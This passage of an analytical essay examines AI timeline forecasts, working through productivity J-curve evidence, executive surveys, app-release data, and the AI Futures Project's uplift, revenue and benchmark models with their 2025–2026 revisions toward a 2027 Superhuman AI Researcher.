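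Developers are releasing more software, but people are not yet using more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them, which better coding agents can't change.

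The 30% rise in releases doesn't measure how much more valuable the software became. A release with twice as many new features still counts once, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. The study also infers the bottleneck from the shrinking gains, whereas He and colleagues could observe what happened to review.

At Kokotajlo's pace of five months per doubling of the gain, a forecaster who starts from the 2.8-fold rise in commits would be about 13 months further along the trend than one who starts from the 1.3-fold rise in releases. Neither figure measures uplift inside an AI company. But such a company could do without software engineers only if AI also handled review, integration and release, so a bottleneck at those steps is evidence that the Automated Coder has not arrived, however much code AI writes.

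### The productivity J-curve

The second cause is that statistics miss some output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that we should expect this with a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. To benefit from it, firms have to redesign their processes, train workers and develop new products. This intangible investment creates assets that help the firm for years, but national accounts record it poorly.

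Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. AI then makes every worker 10% more productive. For two years the firm assigns 20 of them to redesigning its processes around AI, and the other 80 produce 88 units of goods a year. The 20 do redesign work worth 22 units a year, which output statistics don't include. In the third year everyone returns to making goods, and the new processes raise output by as much as ten extra workers would. The firm now produces 1.1 × 110 = 121 units a year.

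| Period | Goods produced | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 88 | 88 / 100 = 0.88 | (88 + 22) / 100 = 1.10 |
| Year 3 onwards | 121 | 121 / 100 = 1.21 | 121 / (100 + 10) = 1.10 |

Measured productivity is 20% too low during the reorganization and 10% too high afterwards, because the statistics first leave out the investment and later leave out its contribution to production. Someone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive, while someone who looked only at the jump from 88 to 121 would think AI had raised productivity by 38%. On a graph, the error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing a J.

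Economists can't observe these assets directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer them from share prices. If each dollar a firm spends on computers adds several dollars to its market value, they attribute much of the difference to the training and reorganization that came with the computers. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they estimate that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures once they included intangible assets related to computer hardware and software. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, so a bubble in AI shares would look like a large intangible investment.

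Intangible investment causes a large J-curve distortion only while it is growing unusually fast. Research and development creates large intangible assets, but firms have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the unmeasured investment and the unmeasured benefits roughly cancel out.

### Electricity, computers and American factories

Earlier technologies took a long time to raise measured productivity. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam power took nearly 50 years. Productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year in the first 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The rate of economic growth then doubled for a decade starting in 1915. Factory owners needed about a generation to work out layouts that suited electric power. Computers had been spreading for roughly two decades when the economist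 Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that their effects were visible everywhere except in productivity statistics.

These cases make a long delay for AI plausible, but the dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from hidden investment and how much from slow adoption. If few factories have electric motors, productivity will barely rise, even if it is measured perfectly.

Data on individual factories are more informative. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first in businesses that adopted AI, but early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average. The researchers attribute the initial loss to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs.

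This supports the shape of the J-curve but not the idea that the early losses are an illusion. If a new system disrupts a production line, the factory actually makes less for a while. The later gains were also measured only among firms that survived the disruption, so they overstate what a firm should expect when it adopts AI.

The timing is a poor guide to language models, because the data end before ChatGPT's release and cover industrial uses. An office can start using a chatbot without rearranging machinery, but it may still have to change who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes, which also takes time.

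### What executives report

Surveys of executives show whether firms see a gain from AI and what they are spending to get it. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives, most of them in late 2025. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports that a majority of the firms had invested in AI in 2025 and a much larger share expected to invest in 2026. On average, executives said AI had raised labour productivity and expected further gains.

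Executives perceived larger gains than were measured. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue arrives later. This is plausible because, according to their August 2026 summary, the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. A firm can develop a new product this year and not sell much of it until next year.

But the executives could also be mistaken, as the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were, and executives are further from the work. Surveying the same firms again would help show whether revenue is merely late or the executives overstated the gains. If revenue is late, measured gains should rise to the level that executives reported in 2025.

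Another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found far smaller effects (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026, as summarized by Imas). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Even if they are right, that is less than half a percentage point a year, far below what automating most office work would produce.

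There is better evidence that spending on training and reorganization matters. Imas also describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues, who estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. The gain was 5.9 percentage points larger for each extra percentage point that firms spent on training, and 2.4 points larger for each extra point spent on software and data. Well-managed firms may both train more and use AI better, so training may not account for all of the difference, but the pattern fits the J-curve theory.

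### The J-curve as a defence of early dates

Someone who expects AI to automate most work soon can use the J-curve to explain why economic data don't yet show it. This explanation is reasonable only if firms are making large intangible investments now and measured productivity rises later.

The investment would have to be very large to hide a dramatic gain. If AI has raised a firm's true productivity by a proportion g, and its measured productivity hasn't changed, the share of labour that the firm has diverted to unmeasured work is

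share diverted = g / (1 + g)

For a 10% productivity gain to leave output unchanged, about one worker in eleven would have to move to training and reorganization, and for a doubling, half the workforce would. Managers would notice that many people doing this work, and researchers could survey them about it. Instead, Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" at most firms and consisted mostly of subscriptions. Staff may be spending unrecorded time learning to use those subscriptions, but nobody has shown that this takes close to a tenth of their working hours.

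The history of computing also suggests a limit to how much productivity growth official figures can miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that official figures understated productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017, missing about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year in between. Their 2019 summary gives an earlier estimate, for software alone, of 0.86 points a year in late 2016 and more in the late 1990s. An error of that size matters to economists, but it could not hide the automation of a large share of all jobs. According to the same summary, a technology does not count as general-purpose while investment in it produces no significant intangible assets.

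The later rise may already have begun. According to Imas, Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade, and that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. The economist Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI's effect was visible in the data, later agreed that AI might be contributing. However, one year of growth can have many causes, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model had projected that AI would add only about 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025.

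If Brynjolfsson is right, forecasters can no longer assume that official figures understate AI's benefits, because measured growth overstates actual growth in the later part of the J-curve. Forecasters who attribute weak figures to unmeasured investment should therefore discount strong figures too. They should also say in advance how much intangible investment they expect and when measured productivity should rise. Without signs of either, the simplest explanation for a small measured gain is that the actual gain is small, as Acemoglu's ten-year estimate implies.

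The J-curve also supports late dates for some milestones. If firms need many years to reorganize, weak productivity figures are poor evidence of what AI can do, but a large economic effect will also take many years. A forecaster who uses the theory to dismiss today's figures can't consistently predict that output will surge as soon as AI is capable enough.

The theory also does not explain weak results in a trial that times individual tasks, such as METR's, because no firm was reorganizing while the programmers worked. The closest equivalent would be time that participants spent learning the tools, which might make them faster after the trial ended. The results from He and colleagues seem to fit this, since the developers' gain grew from about 12% at adoption to roughly a doubling after nine months. But AI models were improving over the same months, and the study could not separate the two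 effects.

Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that better models mattered more than users learning to work with them. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain levelled off for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. If better models are the main reason gains increase over time, a forecast that already extends a trend in AI capability should not add a separate allowance for people learning to use AI.

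## How timeline models responded, and what dates real-work measures give

The AI Futures Project published revised forecasts in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026, and explained each change. For most of that time, benchmark scores and modeling choices affected the forecasts more than real-work evidence did.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
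|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | New benchmark results and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New anchors: uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic |

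### From *AI 2027* to the December 2025 model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By publication, the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably come after 2030.

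Lifland's own median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028. He added time because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three years later than its predecessor. The project attributed most of the delay to its modelling assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. For example, suppose full coding automation needs four more years of research at the old pace. The work takes two years if partly automated coding doubles the pace on average, but three years and four months if it raises the pace by only 20%.

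In its August 2026 update, the project said it had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when *AI 2027* came out, but it didn't say why. METR's early-2025 trial supported a lower estimate, but the project explained the December delay by referring to the model, not to any trial.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news articles about the later dates by saying that their medians had shifted gradually. Part of the apparent jump came from comparing the scenario's most likely year with a later median.

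### Why the dates moved earlier in April 2026

In April the AI Futures Project kept the same model and changed its inputs. It switched to METR's newer set of tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one. The faster pace brings the forecast forward by about 13 months over nine doublings, and the lower requirement brings it forward by about six months.

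All of these inputs concern benchmarks. The project mentioned real-world evidence, including Claude Code's annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, to support a change that already followed from the benchmark data. It also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research sooner than the project did.

Adjusting the timeline models directly for real work might not have changed their forecasts much. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. If time horizons double every four months, that gap adds four to six months to a forecast, roughly what Kokotajlo removed when he lowered his threshold. Naam's much larger gaps would add more, but even a 33-fold gap adds less than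 two years unless it keeps widening.

### The uplift model

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two anchors to time horizon and gave the most weight to coding uplift. The simple version of their uplift model has three inputs: current uplift (U₀), the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives (U*), and the number of months (d) in which the gain doubles. The gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially:

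U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Solving for the date gives

months to the milestone = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the figure in the full model, delays it only to September 2028.

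The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported gain doubled about every two months over seven months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model used for the later survey, was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project therefore used the date on which a model that good would have arrived if the trend had held. This stretched the seven months to about twelve and a half and gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

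The full model ties uplift to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. Forecasters set current uplift and how fast it is rising, and the curve then gives the effective compute at which AI can do every task. The top of the curve is set above 100% because a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some tasks to people. Far from the milestone, the full model behaves much like the simple one, but close to it, uplift grows faster than exponentially.

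### How sensitive the date is to measured uplift

The table shows the months from August 2026 to the Automated Coder in the simple model, with Kokotajlo's requirement of 20.

| Current uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 26 | 52 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

With a five-month doubling time, starting from METR's uplift of 1.04 puts the milestone in spring 2030, and starting from the staff's 4 puts it in autumn 2027. The dates are two and a half years apart, although the staff's gain (uplift minus 1) is 75 times METR's. Halving the measured gain always delays the milestone by one doubling time, so lowering the uplift from 2 to 1.5 adds five months. Doubling the doubling time to ten months adds 21 months.

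A better date therefore depends more on knowing how fast uplift is growing than on knowing its current level, but the growth rate is harder to measure. Suppose a company ran two trials six months apart, each with a standard error of 8%, about the same as in METR's first trial, and found uplifts of 2 and 3.3. The best estimate of the doubling time would be five months, but anything from 4.0 to 6.6 months would be within one standard error. That uncertainty alone would put the milestone anywhere from 17 to 28 months after the first trial.

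The model also can't use METR's early-2025 trial, one of the most careful measurements available. The trial found an uplift of 0.84, a gain of −0.16. Doubling a negative gain makes it more negative, so an exponential curve through that point would reach zero uplift in about 13 months. A forecaster has to either leave the trial out or add a term for the time people lose by using AI badly, a loss that shrinks as they learn and the tools improve.

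Extending Kokotajlo's curve backwards shows which other measurements it fits.

| Measurement | Uplift found | Uplift on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, spring 2025 | 0.84 | 1.11 |
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| METR's second experiment, late 2025 | 1.04 for new developers, 1.22 for returning ones | 1.29 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 1.55 |

METR's participants mostly worked outside AI companies, so the curve need not match their results. The two staff surveys are harder to reconcile with it. The curve agrees almost exactly with what staff reported in September 2025, but by April 2026 their reported gain was more than five times the gain on the curve. If the curve is right, staff went from reporting accurately to exaggerating heavily within seven months. Yet the project had defended using the surveys by arguing that the growth rate is sound unless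 exaggeration has increased. Kokotajlo's longer doubling time allows for some increase in exaggeration, but not this much.

### The revenue anchor

For revenue, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve to the leading AI developer's annualized sales and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sales had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue at score E = current revenue × 10^((E − current score)/15)

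The forecaster then guesses what revenue the company would have when it achieved the Automated Coder. Because the revenue forecast is based on the index instead of the calendar, it also changes if data centre construction slows or automated research speeds up progress.

In August the project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth each year. Its forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold a year instead. At sixfold growth a year, revenue rises tenfold for about every 19 points the index gains.

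The date depends heavily on the guessed threshold. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. The table starts from that revenue, applies three invented thresholds, and counts months from mid-August 2026.

| Annual revenue at the milestone | Growing 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
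| $500 billion | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| $1 trillion | 29 | 18 | 14 |
| $5 trillion | 47 | 29 | 22 |

Nobody has a good argument for preferring $1 trillion to $5 trillion. An Automated Coder might save a company a lot of money on salaries and speed up its research long before customers paid for the results. Customers might also pay trillions for AI that still needed human programmers.

### Whether the agreement between methods is good evidence

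The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, so he found the agreement striking and became slightly more confident in his forecast. The agreement would have justified this if the anchors had been three measurements with unrelated errors.

But the errors are related, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method requires a judgement about what the milestone looks like. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views. Lifland also saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. A small bias could be enough to make the methods agree. With sixfold growth, a revenue threshold of about $1.6 trillion gives the same date as Kokotajlo's uplift estimate, and that threshold seems no less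 reasonable than several others.

The methods also share a forecast of how fast AI will improve, so agreement between them can't reveal an error in that forecast. Each anchor determines how much more capable AI must become, and the model's forecast of effective compute then determines when that happens. At 15 index points a year, the index rises about 26 points in 21 months. At 29 points a year, the same rise would take only 11 months, whichever anchor was used.

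Kokotajlo also compared events with the timeline in *AI 2027*, as a fourth method. In April the project judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and by August its estimate was 70% to 90%. Some of the rise came from a change in method, since the project had dropped its older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The date comes from dividing the time the scenario took by the pace:

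months from publication to the milestone = months in the scenario / pace

The project's figures imply that the scenario reaches the Automated Coder about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The scenario did badly on real work, which this average hides. Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the earlier grading, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. Treating 17% as a pace would put the milestone in 2035. The project reasonably objected that much of the shortfall came from its lower estimate of uplift at the start, which doesn't imply slower growth. It also replied that the leading companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

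The project's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but its forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. For the August forecasts, they therefore assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. These dates should be earlier than forecasts of what will actually happen, unless the chance of a deliberate slowdown is negligible.

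The forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### The November 2026 revision

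Less than three months later, the project changed its forecast far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his median had been around 2030.

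The biggest single cause was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues calculate would mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had also forecast a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, as Mowshowitz notes.

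METR collected this evidence inside a working company, but the central measurement is a benchmark trend. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the rate as about 15 index points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's index, so the scales may not match exactly, but the rate in the project's August model was also 15 points a year. If METR is right, the error was in the forecast that all three anchors shared.

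The finding also casts doubt on the correction for Claude Mythos Preview. The project had treated that model as a temporary jump above the trend, so it lengthened the doubling time of uplift. If progress really had accelerated, the correction removed some real improvement.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
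| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Of these, the staff estimates come closest to measuring people's productivity, and they give the latest date. They may also be too high, which would make the true date even later. But Lifland and colleagues think a steady exponential may be too conservative because it ignores the effect of automation on later progress.

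The February 2027 date comes from running the August model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. These are unusual runs in which AI already had good research taste. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

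METR's estimate can also be used in the simple uplift model, because it implies a researcher uplift of about 2.7 under Greenblatt's formula. By Kwa's method, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, coding uplift must be about 7. Kokotajlo's August curve doesn't reach that level until September 2027. If uplift is already at 7, his five-month doubling time would put the arrival of the Automated Coder around July 2027. If AI speeds up all research work equally, coding uplift is 2.7 and the date is April 2028, barely earlier than his August estimate. How much METR's finding should move the date therefore depends on which parts of research AI is speeding up.

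### Reasons to doubt the 2027 dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before deciding that people were reacting to them too strongly. He argues that computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also run more experiments between training runs. If AI therefore caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, it made progress 1.45 times as fast. If it caused a fifth, it made progress 1.18 times as fast, a speedup within the range Greenblatt had expected.

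METR also would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, and says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. A forecaster who trusted the August model would start from odds of about 24 to 1 against a speed-up that large, and would reach even odds only if METR's findings were about 24 times as likely under that speed-up as under a smaller one. Someone who already thought the model overconfident and gave the speed-up a 15% chance would need a ratio of only about 6. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary.

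Tadepalli's other objection concerns Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the project gives a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that an automated researcher could quickly produce an AI that outperforms experts in law, medicine or management. People who expect later dates often think progress in those fields will depend on collecting data from them, which faster programming does little to speed up. METR's report contains no evidence on this question, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about this.

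Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly below even. He would be surprised if one had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He also criticizes forecasters for changing their dates so much after a report that agreed with what AI companies had been saying. His criticism has some merit when applied to the project, which in April had given company researchers' predictions only a little weight.

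Recent forecasting records support earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that things the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Only short-range predictions can be checked after 18 months, so this record is weaker evidence about who is right on the automation of most jobs.

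Lifland's experience shows the risk of correcting for the last mistake. He lengthened his forecasts in 2025 because the model might contain errors, and in August 2026 he thought events had proved him right. He lengthened them again, by less, for the same reason, but the next large error he found was in the opposite direction.

### The dates side by side

The table puts the main extrapolations on one scale. Each row extends a single measure and ignores the forecasters' later adjustments.

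| Measure extended | Milestone | Date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, doubling every four months | Automated Coder | Early 2029 | A one-year horizon is enough |
| Coding uplift of 2, gain doubling every five months | Automated Coder | May 2028 | Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift is right |
| Coding uplift of 1.04, same doubling time | Automated Coder | Spring 2030 | METR's result applies to AI companies in August 2026 |
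| Revenue growing sixfold a year | Automated Coder | September 2027 to January 2029 | The threshold is between $500 billion and $5 trillion |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Superhuman AI Researcher | Late 2027 | The company's classifications are accurate |
| Staff estimates of labour uplift | Superhuman AI Researcher | Mid-2028 | Staff exaggerate by a constant factor at most |
| Remote Labor Index, in log-odds | Half of the test's projects | Early 2027 | Two scores define the trend |
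| NVIDIA's revenue, with slowing growth | All remote work | About 2045 | Erdil's choice of slowdown |

Real-work measures can give earlier or later dates than benchmarks. Coding uplift, for example, gives an earlier date than time horizon if current uplift is 2 and a later one if it is 1.04. The choice of milestone affects the dates more, since Erdil's date is for automating all remote work, while most of the others concern a single kind of work inside AI companies.

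Some of the dates also conflict. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be able to code, so it should not arrive before the Automated Coder. But the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, several months before the Automated Coder date from Kokotajlo's August uplift estimates. At least one of those trends must change, or one of the starting points must be wrong.

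The table omits economy-wide data because extrapolating them gives no believable date. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. At that rate, AI would take about 150 years to double output per worker, and that would hold only if AI had stopped improving.
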